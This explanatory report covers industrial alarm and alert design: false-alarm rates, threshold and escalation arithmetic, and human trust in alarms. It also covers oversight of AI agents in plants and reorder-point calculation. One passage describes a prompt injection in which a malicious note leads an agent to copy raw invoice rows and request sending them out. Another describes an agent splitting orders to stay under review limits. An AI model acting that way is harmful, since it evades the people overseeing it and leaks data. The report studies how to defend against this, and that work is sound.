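The alarm priorities gave the operators little help. According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, the system had 2,040 alarms and showed most of them as high priority, although many were only for information. It did not distinguish safety-critical alarms from the rest, so an alarm about the filling drum would have looked much like one about a pump stopped on purpose.

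The operators' screens also showed the plant in separate pieces, with no summary comparing how much liquid was entering and leaving each section. Such a summary could have revealed that liquid was going into the vessel and not coming out, whatever the valve display showed. Fewer alarms would have given the operators time to think, but they might still have trusted the valve display.

HSE blamed other failures as well as the alarms. Texaco had earlier modified the equipment for emptying the flare drum without properly assessing what would happen if a lot of liquid arrived at once, and managers could have shut the cracker down hours before the explosion. HSE recommended that plants limit alarms to the number an operator can effectively monitor and make the safety-critical ones stand out. It also said that the ultimate safety of a plant should not depend on an operator's response to an alarm.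 Researchers who later visited other sites for HSE concluded that similar alarm problems were widespread in industry.

*Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, a review by Stanton, Harrison and colleagues, found that published attempts to reduce the number of alarms were less successful than engineers had expected, apparently because operators lost information they had been using. For example, an operator may never act on a certain low-flow alarm but use it to work out which pump failed first.

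Alarm counts also don't show whether the alarms were useful. *Quality vs. quantity of alarm messages* points out that most standards and guidelines measure the load on operators, and few consider what operators do in response. A console with one alarm every ten minutes would meet EEMUA's target for normal running even if every alarm were false.

### Why most alerts can be false when the detector is good

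Suppose that software checks the moulding plant's pump bearings for wear, and that a bearing is worn in 0.5 per cent of checks. The software detects 95 per cent of worn bearings, and it wrongly raises an alert in 5 per cent of checks on healthy ones. Most of its alerts would be false, although many people would guess that they are nearly always right. In 100,000 checks, the results would be as follows.

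| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worn bearing | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| Healthy bearing | 4,975 | 94,525 | 99,500 |
| Total | 5,450 | 94,550 | 100,000 |

Of the 5,450 alerts, 475 are real, which is about 8.7 per cent. Statisticians call this share the positive predictive value. If *p* is the share of checks with a fault, *d* the share of faults detected and *f* the share of healthy checks that raise an alert, then

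positive predictive value = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The share of alerts that are real is low because healthy bearings outnumber worn ones by 199 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces far more alerts than the worn bearings do. Catching every worn bearing would raise the share only to 9.1 per cent. Reducing false alerts from 5 to 1 per cent of healthy checks would raise it to 32 per cent. Using the original detector only on old pumps, where perhaps 5 per cent of the bearings checked are worn, would raise it to 50 per cent.

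Because plants look for rare faults, often only a small share of warnings are true. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, note that this is typical of automated danger detectors, even very sensitive ones with very strict thresholds. Löwenmark and colleagues' figure for condition monitoring is similarly low, at under 20 per cent.

The system would seem unreliable to the analyst. If the errors are independent, there is about a 40 per cent chance that ten alerts in a row will all be false. The false alerts would also add to the analyst's workload. In a large works with 1,000 pumps that the software checks daily, the analyst would get about 55 alerts a day, fewer than five of them real. Checking them all at five minutes each would take more than four and a half hours.

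When the same software raises no alert, it is correct 99.97 per cent of the time, because only 25 of those 94,550 checks involve a worn bearing. This share is called the negative predictive value. An analyst who doubts the alerts but leaves a pump alone when it has none is therefore using the system sensibly.

### When is it reasonable to ignore an alert?

When 8.7 per cent of alerts are real, the plant must respond to about 11.5 alerts, on average, to find one worn bearing. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost of each response and the cost of a missed fault.

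Suppose opening up a bearing costs £1,000 in labour and lost production, and a seized bearing costs £8,000. Opening one after every alert would cost about £11,500 for each seizure prevented, which is more than letting the bearings fail. Checking only the vibration recording, at five minutes per alert, would take the analyst about an hour for each real fault found, which is clearly worth it. The analyst can therefore reasonably refuse to send a technician after every alert, but still has good reason to check every recording. Even when an alert is probably false, wear is more than 17 times as likely as it was before the alert.

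Ignoring alerts is harder to defend when a fault could injure someone, because even a small chance of a real fault then justifies an expensive check. It is also a mistake to rely on last year's experience after conditions have changed. If maintenance staff have replaced the loose cables that caused most of the false alerts, or the pumps have aged, a much larger share of new alerts may be real, and an analyst who no longer opens them will be slow to find out.

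Distrust of one alarm may also spread to others. An operator who has learned to dismiss the level alarm on a tank with a faulty sensor may start dismissing level alarms on tanks with good sensors. It would be more sensible to dismiss only the alarms with a bad record, but the operator would have to remember which ones those are, and few people could do that for a system with 2,000 alarms.

People seem to respond to alarms less often when fewer of them are true. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave people alarms with different chances of being true. About 90 per cent of the participants matched their response rate to that chance, so they would answer roughly half the alarms if half were true. The other 10 per cent or so answered nearly all or nearly none.

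Matching does badly when nothing distinguishes one alarm from another. Suppose that three quarters of alarms are true, and that answering a false one is as bad as missing a true one. Always answering is right 75 per cent of the time. Answering a random three quarters is right only 62.5 per cent of the time, because the person skips some true alarms and still answers some false ones. An analyst who used matching with the pump software would open a random 8.7 per cent of its alerts and find about 41 of the 475 worn bearings the software had detected.

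An experienced analyst can usually use knowledge of the equipment to choose which alerts to open. For example, the analyst may know that a technician serviced one pump yesterday, or that another has been getting noisier for a month. An analyst who uses such clues might open one alert in ten and still catch most of the faults. As with approval rates, the response rate alone does not show whether staff are choosing well or have given up.

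### False alarms, misses and two kinds of trust

The psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguishes compliance, which is responding to an alert, from reliance, which is taking silence to mean that nothing is wrong. The two may require different kinds of trust. In his analysis, compliance should depend only on how often alerts are true, and reliance only on how often nothing is wrong when the system is silent. False alarms would then make people slower or less willing to respond, while misses would make them go back to checking the equipment themselves.

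Engineers care about this because they can usually trade one error for the other by moving a threshold. If each error affected only one kind of behaviour, they could predict fairly easily how a change would affect users.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested the idea on 32 students. Each student used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge on the same screen. The student had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, which happened in half of the 80 half-minute trials. One group had no help, and a second had an automatic alarm that was always right. The third group's alarm caught all 40 of these failures but also gave 32 false alarms. The fourth group's alarm gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew in advance what type of error to expect.

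The misses had the effect Meyer's analysis predicts. When the miss-prone alarm sounded, students responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as those with the perfect alarm. They did not trust its silence, and caught about 95 per cent of the failures it missed themselves. However, they tracked less well than students with the perfect alarm because they kept looking away to read the gauge.

False alarms hurt performance more. Students in the false-alarm group took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, apparently because they checked the gauge before pressing the key, yet they still accepted about a third of the false alarms. They detected failures less well than the group with no alarm, and they tracked the target worse than students with the perfect alarm even on trials when no alarm sounded. Their alarm never missed a failure, so they could have ignored the gauge while it was silent, but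 evidently they didn't. The false alarms had reduced their reliance on the alarm's silence as well as their compliance when it sounded.

Dixon and colleagues therefore doubted that compliance and reliance are independent. They suggested several explanations. The extra sounds may have disrupted the tracking, in which case trust had little to do with it. False alarms are also more obvious than misses, so they may make people think the whole system is bad. Or students may have watched the gauge to be ready for the next doubtful alarm. The researchers could not rule out that compliance and reliance both come from a single level of trust, which false alarms lower more than misses do.

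Unusually, each faulty alarm in the experiment made only one kind of error. In 2012, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, used systems that made both kinds. Sixty students looked at blurred grids of digits, somewhat like luggage scans, and decided whether each contained a 3. In the aided rounds, they saw a cue before each image, red to signal a 3 or green to signal none. The researchers measured compliance by how much more willing students were to report a 3 after a red cue than with no cue, and reliance by how much less willing they were after a green one.

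For half the students, red cues were right 90 per cent of the time, while green cues were right either 75 or 95 per cent of the time. The accuracy of the green cues made no significant difference to compliance. For the other half, green cues were always right 90 per cent of the time, while red cues were right either 75 or 95 per cent of the time. These students relied on the green cues when the red cues were 95 per cent accurate, but showed no reliance on them when the red cues were 75 per cent accurate.

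This supports Dixon and colleagues' finding that false alarms reduce reliance too. It also weakens the explanation that people notice false alarms more than misses, because every image had a visible cue and students learned after each one whether they had been right. With only about 15 students in each group, however, the study may have been too small to detect a modest effect of misses on compliance.

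Another explanation, from Wiczorek and colleagues, is that people fear missing something more than they fear a false alarm. If so, they would start checking for themselves whenever either kind of error lowered their confidence in a system. Wiczorek and colleagues cite work by Gérard and Manzey in which a few misses cut reliance sharply, while compliance fell only after a larger rise in the share of false alarms. On that evidence, misses do at least as much harm as false alarms. The experiments agree more on the direction of the effects than on which error does more harm, which may well depend on the task.

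The students in Wiczorek's experiment also trusted the cues too little. All four groups would have done better if they had followed every cue without looking at the image. An unreliable system can therefore do harm when people ignore its good advice, as well as when it makes mistakes.

False alarms could matter more in a plant than in these laboratories. In the experiments, faults occurred in half the trials, and 56 per cent of the alarms were true in Dixon's group with false alarms, a far better record than that of the pump software. The students also learned about misses straight away. A technician who opens a healthy bearing finds out the same day that the alert was false, but when the software misses a worn bearing, it may run for weeks before it seizes. By then, the analyst may have seen hundreds of false alerts for each miss.

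## How should thresholds for alerting and escalating be set?

Setting a threshold means deciding how many false alarms and how many misses are acceptable. For an alarm on a process heading towards a hard limit, the threshold depends mainly on how much time people need to respond. For an alert about a fault that may not exist, such as a worn bearing, it depends on how probable the fault is and how serious a false alarm or a miss would be.

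### Leaving enough time to act

One of the principles in HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* is that operators should have time to carry out a defined response before the situation gets worse. Suppose an interlock shuts down a unit when a vessel is 90 per cent full, and a blocked outlet would make the level rise by one percentage point a minute. The operator takes one minute to notice the alarm, four to work out what is wrong, one to choose a response and three to get a drain valve opened. The level rises for another two minutes while the valve takes effect. The response therefore takes 11 minutes. If the gauge can also read two points too low, then

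alarm limit = hard limit − rate of rise × response time − gauge error = 90 − 1 × 11 − 2 = 77 per cent.

Step Change in Safety's alarm management guidance, *Human Factors*, lists a similar breakdown (detection, diagnosis, planning and action) as good practice where a plant relies on people to answer high-priority alarms.

If the level could rise twice as fast, the limit would have to be 66 per cent. But if the vessel often reaches 70 per cent in normal running, an alarm at 66 per cent would sound nearly every day, and operators would learn to ignore it. No limit would work in that case, so engineers would have to slow the inflow, fit a valve that the operator can open from the control room, or rely on the interlock.

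The time available to respond can vary widely even among similar faults. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) simulated a chemical plant with a reactor and a distillation column. When one of four pumps failed and nobody intervened, the plant shut down after about 7, 12, 39 or 71 minutes, depending on the pump. Their software estimates the time left by dividing the distance to the limit by the current rate of change. They treat the result only as a short-term indicator because the rate may change.

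The operator's response time is harder to determine. Emerson's *Alarm Rationalization* (2019) notes that engineers estimate it rather than calculate it, usually in bands such as under 5 minutes or 5 to 15 minutes. Even with enough time, the operator may not respond correctly. ISA (2016) asks whether a designer could confidently assume that an operator would fail only once in 100 alarms. HSE's *Control systems* gives one failure in 100 as the best case and one in 10 as typical.

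*Use Alarm Management to Make Your Plant Safer*, by the safety consultancy exida, gives an example of how much the operator's failure rate affects risk. A plant loses its cooling water once every two years, but several protections, including the operator's response to an alarm, make a fire unlikely. If the operator fails 20 per cent of the time, there are about two fires in 100,000 years. A failure rate of 60 per cent would triple that. exida warns that even 20 per cent may be optimistic, because safety-critical alarms tend to sound during major upsets, when operators are busiest.

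Plants manage some alarms more strictly than others. According to HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, an alarm that a plant relies on to prevent a major accident needs more documentation, training and testing than a general alarm. If the plant claims that the alarm cuts the risk by more than a factor of ten, the whole arrangement, including the operator, counts as a safety instrumented system, the same category as an interlock.

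### Stopping repeated alarms

If an alarm is set at 77 per cent, a level that hovers around that value could set it off dozens of times an hour. A deadband prevents this by making the alarm clear at a different value from the one that triggers it. With a deadband of two points, the alarm sounds at 77 per cent and clears only when the level falls below 75. An on delay makes the system wait before sounding the alarm, in case the reading is a brief spike, and an off delay makes it wait before clearing the alarm.

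Vyas and Mercangöz's software uses a kind of on delay, confirming a fault only after three abnormal readings in a row, taken half a minute apart. In tests, it confirmed three sudden faults within two minutes. It took 8.5 minutes to confirm a valve's gradual loss of capacity, mostly because the pressure had to drift far enough to look abnormal.

An on delay reduces the time the operator has to respond. In the vessel example, a one-minute delay would require a limit of 76 per cent instead of 77. This is easy to overlook because ISA's *Basic Alarm Design* (2024) assumes that engineers choose deadbands and delays after they have set the limit and priority. Whoever adds a delay at that stage should check that the remaining time is enough.

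### Setting priorities

In Emerson's version of alarm rationalisation, the team keeps an alarm only if it signals an abnormal condition, has a consequence if ignored, gives the operator something useful to do in time, matters in the plant's current state, and does not duplicate another alarm. Acknowledging the alarm or writing in a logbook does not count as a useful action.

The team then looks up the priority in a table of consequence against available time. A simplified table might look like this.

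| Consequence of inaction | Under 5 minutes | 5 to 15 minutes | Over 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone could be hurt | High | High | Medium |
| The unit shuts down | High | Medium | Low |
| Some product is wasted | Medium | Low | Low |

The vessel alarm would get medium priority, because the level takes 13 minutes to rise from 77 to 90 per cent and the result is a shutdown. Emerson advises teams to count only the direct consequence and assume that other protections will work. Otherwise, people can imagine a chain of failures that makes almost any alarm critical, and operators end up with a screen full of high-priority alarms.

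The right setting may depend on what the plant is doing. Emerson gives the example of a steam generator that can be bypassed while the rest of the plant runs. A low level is a high-priority alarm when the generator is running but is irrelevant when it is shut down, so software can suppress the alarm then. The high-level alarm stays on because a high level would be unexpected in an idle generator. Emerson, which sells software for this, cites an industry finding that ordinary rationalisation has little to do with peak alarm rates.

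Emerson says the work can occupy two operators, a supervisor and two engineers for up to eight weeks on one typical unit. To save time, it advises teams not to discuss how probable an alarm is. That makes sense for a vessel level, where the gauge is usually right and the team only has to decide what to do. The advice is less suitable for bearing wear, because most of those alerts are false and whether anyone should respond depends largely on how probable a fault is.

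### Weighing a needless alert against a missed fault

Let *p* be the probability of a fault given the measurements. C_FA is the cost of a needless alert, and C_miss is the loss that an alert would avert if the fault were real. Alerting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)C_FA, and staying silent has an expected cost of *p*C_miss. The system should alert when silence costs more, which means when

*p* > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss).

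Suppose an alert about the moulding plant's pump sends a technician to check it with a handheld vibration meter, at a cost of £100. A seized bearing costs £8,000. Replacing a worn one in time costs £3,000 including the visit, so a correct alert saves £5,000. The alert is therefore worth sending when the probability that the bearing is worn exceeds 100/5,100, or about 2 per cent. The threshold is so low because a visit costs far less than a seizure, which justifies checking even a pump that is about 98 per cent likely to be healthy.

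Before the software analyses a vibration recording, the chance of wear is 0.5 per cent, or odds of 1 to 199. The threshold corresponds to odds of 1 to 50, or about 2 per cent. To reach it, a recording must be about four times as likely to occur with a worn bearing as with a healthy one. An alert from the software described earlier is 19 times as likely with a worn bearing, so it raises the chance of wear to 8.7 per cent, well above the threshold.

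The threshold depends on what the alert makes people do. If staff opened up the bearing immediately, at a cost of £1,000, the threshold would be about 17 per cent, so the plant should send the technician first. In old pumps, 5 per cent of bearings are worn, so the probability of wear is above the 2 per cent threshold for sending a technician before anyone looks at a recording. Regular inspections make more sense for these pumps than waiting for alerts.

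Rough cost estimates are often good enough. If a correct alert saved only £2,500, the threshold would be 3.8 per cent, and if it saved £10,000, it would be 1 per cent. An alert at 8.7 per cent is worth a visit in either case. The rule assumes that staff act on the alert. If they respond properly 80 per cent of the time, the expected saving falls to £4,000 and the threshold rises to 2.4 per cent. For faults that could injure someone, the threshold should not be based on money alone.

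### Limited attention and limited staff

The £100 covers the technician's time but leaves out any effect on how people treat later alerts. If one more alert makes staff slightly less attentive, and the resulting losses come to *A*, the alert is worthwhile only when

*p* > (C_FA + *A*) / (C_FA + C_miss).

Suppose each extra alert lowers the chance that staff will catch each of the next 20 real faults by 0.2 percentage points. At £5,000 a fault, *A* is £200. This raises the threshold from 2 to about 6 per cent, so the evidence must be about 12 times as likely with a fault as without one, rather than four times.

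The 0.2 points are a guess, and a plant would struggle to measure the true figure. A correct alert may even make people more attentive. If only false alerts did harm, the threshold would be almost the same, at 5.7 per cent. Panigrahi (2026), in *The Real Constraint on Agentic AI Is the Control Logic Around It*, argues that beyond a certain number of checks, each extra check makes a plant less safe because people start approving by reflex. Panigrahi is an executive at a company that sells software to manufacturers and does not report what that number is. The formula at least shows what a plant would have to find out.

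Sometimes the limit is the number of visits staff can make in a shift. In the plant with 1,000 pumps, the software raises about 55 alerts a day. Suppose it can also sort them by probability.

| Chance of wear | Alerts per day | Worn bearings among them |
|---|---|---|
| 40 per cent | 5 | 2.0 |
| 12 per cent | 15 | 1.8 |
| 2.7 per cent | 35 | 0.9 |

All 55 are above the 2 per cent threshold. If technicians can make only 20 visits, they should take the top two groups, which contain about 80 per cent of the worn bearings. In effect, the threshold is now somewhere between 2.7 and 12 per cent. Each visit in the bottom group would still save about £38 more than it costs, or about £1,300 a day for all 35. A manager can compare this with the cost of getting another technician at short notice.

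When machines differ in importance, staff should rank alerts by expected saving instead of probability. A 3 per cent chance of losing a £100,000 machine matters more than a 40 per cent chance of losing £5,000. If the number of visits is fixed and a batch of faulty bearings produces 40 strong alerts in one day, half of them will go unchecked unless someone escalates the problem.

### Building an escalation ladder

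The same arithmetic applies to escalation. If half an hour of a manager's time costs £50 and a wrong decision costs £5,000, escalating pays when it makes the right decision at least one percentage point more likely. A manager who knows less about bearings than the analyst may not improve the odds that much. Escalation is more useful when the manager has something the analyst lacks, such as the authority to stop the line.

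A plant could combine two ways of deciding which automated actions to escalate. *Atomic Decision Boundaries* (2026) proposes that software allow, refuse or escalate each action an automated system requests. The software escalates only when the rules don't determine whether the action is permissible, so nobody has to spend time rejecting plainly forbidden actions. Panigrahi's scheme lets low-risk, familiar actions proceed, pauses moderate ones for a quick confirmation, and escalates anything very risky or unfamiliar, so a person would review a dangerous action even if the rules allowed it.

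| Step | Pump bearing | Resin order | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| System acts and keeps a record | Takes extra vibration recordings | Sends a routine order | Nothing further |
| Analyst or planner decides | Chance of wear is above the threshold | Order is twice the usual size | Goes to the shift supervisor |
| Manager decides | Repair would stop the moulding line | Order is very large and cannot be cancelled | Goes to the manager on call |
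| Interlock acts | Pump reaches a dangerous temperature | Does not apply | No response needed |

A decision needs more human oversight when the consequences are more severe or the system is more uncertain. An unlikely fault should be treated differently from one whose likelihood is unknown. The system can stay silent if good data put the chance of wear at 1 per cent, but if the sensor has failed, it has no basis for an estimate and should report that to someone. Reversibility also matters, because reviewing an action afterwards works only while someone can still undo it. For example, a planner can cancel a resin order until the supplier loads the truck.

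Engineers can set the time allowed before an unanswered alert escalates by working backwards from the harm, as they do for an alarm limit. If a bearing could seize in an hour, and the manager needs 20 minutes to decide and 15 to have the line stopped, the system should escalate an unanswered alert within 25 minutes. The alert should go to a different person, since repeating it won't reach someone who is away from their desk. The plant also has to decide in advance what happens if nobody answers.

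In four of Vyas and Mercangöz's simulated faults, the column's condenser lost most of its cooling. They checked a list of single actions an agent could take, and none kept the plant within its limits. Escalating was therefore the right response, although a combination of actions might have worked. Without intervention, the plant shut down between 9 and 13 minutes after the fault, so an operator who read the escalation 15 minutes after it was sent would have been too late to prevent the shutdown.

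### Can an AI agent's confidence serve as a trigger?

An agent can attach a number to each proposal, such as "97 per cent confident", and escalate when the number is low. The number is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 97 per cent of the proposals marked "97 per cent confident" turn out to be right.

Suppose reviewing a resin order costs £20 and catching a wrong one saves £380 after paying for the review. The planner should then review any order with more than a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. An order that the system rates 97 per cent likely to be right would go out unreviewed. If only 80 per cent of such orders are right, then for every hundred left unreviewed, the plant loses £7,600 on the 20 wrong ones and saves only £1,600 by not reviewing the other 80.

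To correct the system's stated confidence, the plant can group past proposals by that confidence and count how many in each group were right. If only 80 per cent of the proposals marked "97 per cent" were right, the system should treat that mark as 80 per cent. The count must include some orders that nobody would normally review, or the plant will not learn about mistakes in those orders. It also takes more cases than people may expect, since even 60 orders in a row without an error are only just enough to suggest that the error rate is below 5 per cent. The old counts could also stop being valid when the model is updated.

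Calibration is not sufficient either. An agent that was right 80 per cent of the time and reported 80 per cent confidence in every order would be perfectly calibrated, but the planner could not use its confidence to decide which orders to check. Panigrahi recommends checking whether the cases a system marks as uncertain are the ones that later need correction, which would expose this problem.

A plant can also use an agent's record instead of its self-assessment. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, propose estimating the agent's accuracy on each type of step from logs and updating the estimate after every success or failure. For example, a plant might start by treating an agent as if it had got 9 out of 10 steps right. After 20 more successes and 5 failures, the estimate would be 29 out of 35, or 83 per cent.

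### What should an approval request show?

A person who approves each step separately can still miss what the steps add up to. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A malicious note in a document tricks the agent into copying raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the file. In a plant, an agent could similarly place four resin orders that are each just small enough to avoid the manager's review but together overfill the silo.

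Hossain and colleagues divided 80 volunteers among four approval screens. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. The first screen showed a short description of the action, and the second showed its exact details. The third added the user's instructions and a full chronological log. The fourth contained the same facts as the log, but linked the relevant events and stated their combined effect in a sentence, without saying whether it was allowed.

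| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Instructions and log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| Combined effect | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the combined effect added about eight percentage points after adjustment, but the plausible range ran from a 20-point improvement to a 4-point worsening. The combined-effect screen made no difference when the violation depended on a link across several steps, which is presumably where people needed the most help. The volunteers also saw far more bad requests than a planner would, which may have made them more suspicious.

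The software behind the screen can block actions without a person. In tests with two small language models, it cut the number of malicious runs that ended in an unauthorised action from 52 to 6 out of 120 with one model, and from 58 to 7 out of 120 with the other. It also stopped four legitimate tasks per model. The software kept a record of where each file came from and returned "unknown" when that record was incomplete. In a test with missing records, blocking every unknown cut the share of legitimate tasks completed to 77 per cent. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending unknowns to a person with a note of what is missing, which would suit the ladder described above.

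### How often should an agent ask?

An agent that is right 90 per cent of the time at each step has a 35 per cent chance of getting ten steps in a row right. Checking every step would catch mistakes early but might take as long as doing the job by hand, while an early mistake can spoil everything after it if the work is checked only at the end.

Zhou and colleagues watched eight people supervise commercial agents to see how they dealt with mistakes. People usually looked at the result and, if it was wrong, went through the steps from the beginning, found the first error, explained the correction and waited for the agent to redo the rest. The researchers then built a model that finds the schedule of checks with the lowest expected total time for this process. In one five-step example, the first two steps are 70 per cent reliable and the others 85 to 90 per cent. Once the user has confirmed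 the first step, the best schedule has checks after the second and third steps, then none until the end.

In a test of the model, 48 participants supervised a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Scheduled checks cut the average time by about 14 per cent, from 265 seconds when participants checked only at the end to 229 seconds. They saved 29 per cent of the time when the agent's mistake came early and almost none when it came in the middle, but added 4.5 per cent when it came late. Thirty-nine of the 48 participants preferred the scheduled checks.

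A plant should be careful about copying the schedule. Six of each participant's seven tasks contained an error, and the session took about 15 minutes, so people had little time to fall into a habit of approving. The simulated agent was also error-prone, and a more reliable one would need fewer checks. Most importantly, the model counts only time and assumes that the agent can redo any mistake, but an agent can't undo draining the wrong tank. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future work consider compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems, and a plant would want those checks from the start.

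### Screening an agent's proposals before they reach the plant

In an emergency, a person may not have time to review each proposal, so some researchers have software do it. In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) used simulations of a mixing unit and a chemical reactor to test a validator like the one described earlier. The validator simulates each recovery plan from a language model, then checks the result against interlocks and operating limits. If the plan fails, the model gets the reasons and tries again. If no plan passes before the time or attempts run out, a safety system takes over.

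The system recovered from every fault in 60 runs of the mixing unit and in 28 of 30 runs of the reactor when it used GPT-4.1-mini, the better of two small models. With GPT-4o-mini, it recovered in 51 of the mixing unit runs and 23 of the reactor runs. A typical run took between half a minute and a minute. Retrying helped with slips but not with misunderstandings. When the reactor's cooling valve stuck, GPT-4o-mini failed in six of ten runs, and none of the runs that needed a retry succeeded. The simulator can check a plan only against faults engineers have already modelled, so a person would still have to deal with an unfamiliar fault.

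In OperAItor, Vyas and Mercangöz put language models through 20 fault scenarios and tested each model with five setups: no screening, a second call to the same model as a judge, a simulation of the next 30 minutes, a set of rules, and the rules plus a simulation. The rules check whether the agent has the authority for the action, cites real measurements, follows the operating procedure and has a recovery plan where one is required. The rules treat a diagnosis from a language model as a guess, not as evidence. With the simulation added, the system also rejects an action that would cross a safety limit or bring the plant much closer to one than doing nothing would.

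Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of the 20 scenarios. The table gives the number of stops with one.

| Screening | GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | GPT-5 nano, decisions only at new events | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| Same model as judge | 11 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| Simulation | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Rules | 5 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
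| Rules and simulation | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

Every version did better than no agent, but no screening method was best throughout. Each combination ran only once per scenario, so differences of one or two stops could be due to chance. The rules seem to have helped the weakest model, Llama 3.2 3B, a great deal, perhaps partly because they made it fill in a structured form. When a single pump failed, the model started the spare within 2.5 minutes with the rules but did nothing without screening.

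The judge made results worse in two of the five columns. A model that reviews its own proposals may repeat its mistakes, and this judge could not simulate what a proposal would do. In one scenario, a drum was leaking and an unscreened agent lowered the drum's target level, which drained it faster. The plant stopped about 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with 36 minutes when no agent intervened. With the simulation, the agent cut production instead, and the plant kept running.

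These results make simulation look better than it would in a real plant, because the simulator was an exact copy of the plant, and no real plant has one. Vyas and Mercangöz also paused the plant while the agent made each decision. With GPT-5 nano in the event-driven version, a decision took 8 seconds on average without screening, 28 with the rules and 118 with simulation. With Qwen3 8B, the rules and simulation together took 398 seconds, or more than six and a half minutes, and the fastest pump failure stopped the plant in about seven minutes. Screening time therefore counts towards the response time, like the operator's walk to the valve. All four models tested are small and weaker than the best available in 2026, and faster hardware would shorten these times.

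### Who should own a threshold?

Panigrahi argues that the people who run the process should set the thresholds, with help from the IT department and the software supplier. A supplier wants settings that work for many customers, and IT cares most about security and keeping systems running. Neither knows what a needless stop costs on a particular line or how its machines usually fail. This is a good reason for operations staff to supply the costs in the formula.

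The case for letting production managers and engineers set thresholds alone is weaker than the case for consulting them. A production manager whose bonus depends on output has a reason to set C_miss, the cost assigned to a missed alert, too low, and an engineer who would be blamed for an accident has a reason to set it too high. A safety engineer from outside the production team should have to approve any threshold that protects people. Emerson recommends that alarm rationalisation teams include operators from two different shifts, process, control and safety engineers, and an independent person to lead the discussion.

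Ownership of a threshold must also carry over from one shift to the next. Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021) lists alarm settings that change from one operator to the next as a common problem, and attributes it to the lack of a procedure for changing them. An operator may have a good reason to raise a limit at night to silence a nuisance alarm, but the next operator will not know that the alarm now leaves four minutes to respond instead of 13. The owner should record the old and new values, the reason for the change, and the response time that the new value allows, and should review the threshold when equipment or materials change.

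Such a record would also help after an accident. Chemical Engineering Progress' *Plug Holes in Swiss Cheese Model* (2017) points out that people often blame operators for failures caused by the design of the alarm system. If the alarm left three minutes for a response that takes 11, the operator could not have prevented the shutdown.

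## When should a system reorder materials by itself, and do human overrides help?

A reordering system needs data on how much of a material the plant has, how fast the plant uses it and how long the supplier takes to deliver. When those numbers are right, software does the arithmetic more reliably than a person. Bad automatic orders often come from outdated numbers, and an override helps only if the planner knows something that the numbers don't include.

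### Working out the reorder point

Besides the resin it buys by the truckload, suppose the moulding plant uses a flame-retardant grade that arrives in bags. It uses 40 kg of this a day on average, and delivery takes nine days, so it will use about 360 kg while it waits. If it ordered with exactly 360 kg left, it would run out about half the time, because use is above average in about half of all nine-day periods. The plant therefore keeps some extra, known as safety stock:

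reorder point = expected demand during delivery + safety stock.

The amount of safety stock depends on how much daily use varies. Suppose its standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, is 12 kg. Over nine days, heavy and light days partly cancel out, so the standard deviation of the total grows only with the square root of the number of days. It is 12 × √9 = 36 kg. If the total follows the usual bell curve, it stays below the average plus 1.645 standard deviations 95 per cent of the time. For a 95 per cent chance of no shortage,

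reorder point = 40 × 9 + 1.645 × 36 = 360 + 59 = 419 kg.

The 95 per cent target applies to each order, not to the whole year. A plant that buys 1,000 kg at a time orders about 15 times a year, so it should expect a shortage roughly every 16 months. Raising the target to 99 per cent would take only 25 kg more. As with alert thresholds, the right target depends on the costs, here those of holding extra resin and of stopping the line.

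The formula makes several assumptions. If heavy days come in runs, because one big job lasts all week, the total varies by more than 36 kg. The formula also treats the delivery time as fixed. If that has a standard deviation of two days, the safety stock becomes

1.645 × √(9 × 12² + 40² × 2²) = 144 kg,

and the reorder point rises to 504 kg. Most of this safety stock covers the supplier's unreliability, so a more punctual supplier would save more stock than a better demand forecast. Finally, the formula assumes that the system checks the stock all the time. If it checks once a week, the stock may have been below the reorder point for nearly seven days before an order goes out. The plant then has to cover up to 16 days instead of nine, which takes 719 kg.

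### What happens when delivery slows down?

Suppose the supplier moves its production abroad and delivery now takes 16 days, but nobody updates the nine-day delivery time in the system. The system still reorders when stock falls to 419 kg. At 40 kg a day, that stock lasts about 10.5 days, so the line has no resin for the next five and a half days.

The system reports nothing unusual because it followed the rule, ordering the right quantity from the right supplier on the day recorded stock reached 419 kg. Someone entered the delivery time by hand, perhaps years ago, and a basic ordering rule never compares it with actual delivery dates. A system may flag the order as overdue after nine days, but by then only about 59 kg is left, which will last a day and a half.

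An alert based on the supplier's confirmed delivery date would come much earlier. When the supplier acknowledges the order, software can compare the promised date with the date on which the stock should run out. In this case, the resin would arrive on day 16, but the stock would run out on day 10 or 11. The planner would then have about ten days to find another supplier, pay for faster transport or run a different product. If the supplier doesn't confirm dates, software can compare the last few delivery times with the stored one. This can catch a gradual slowdown, but not the first late delivery after a sudden change.

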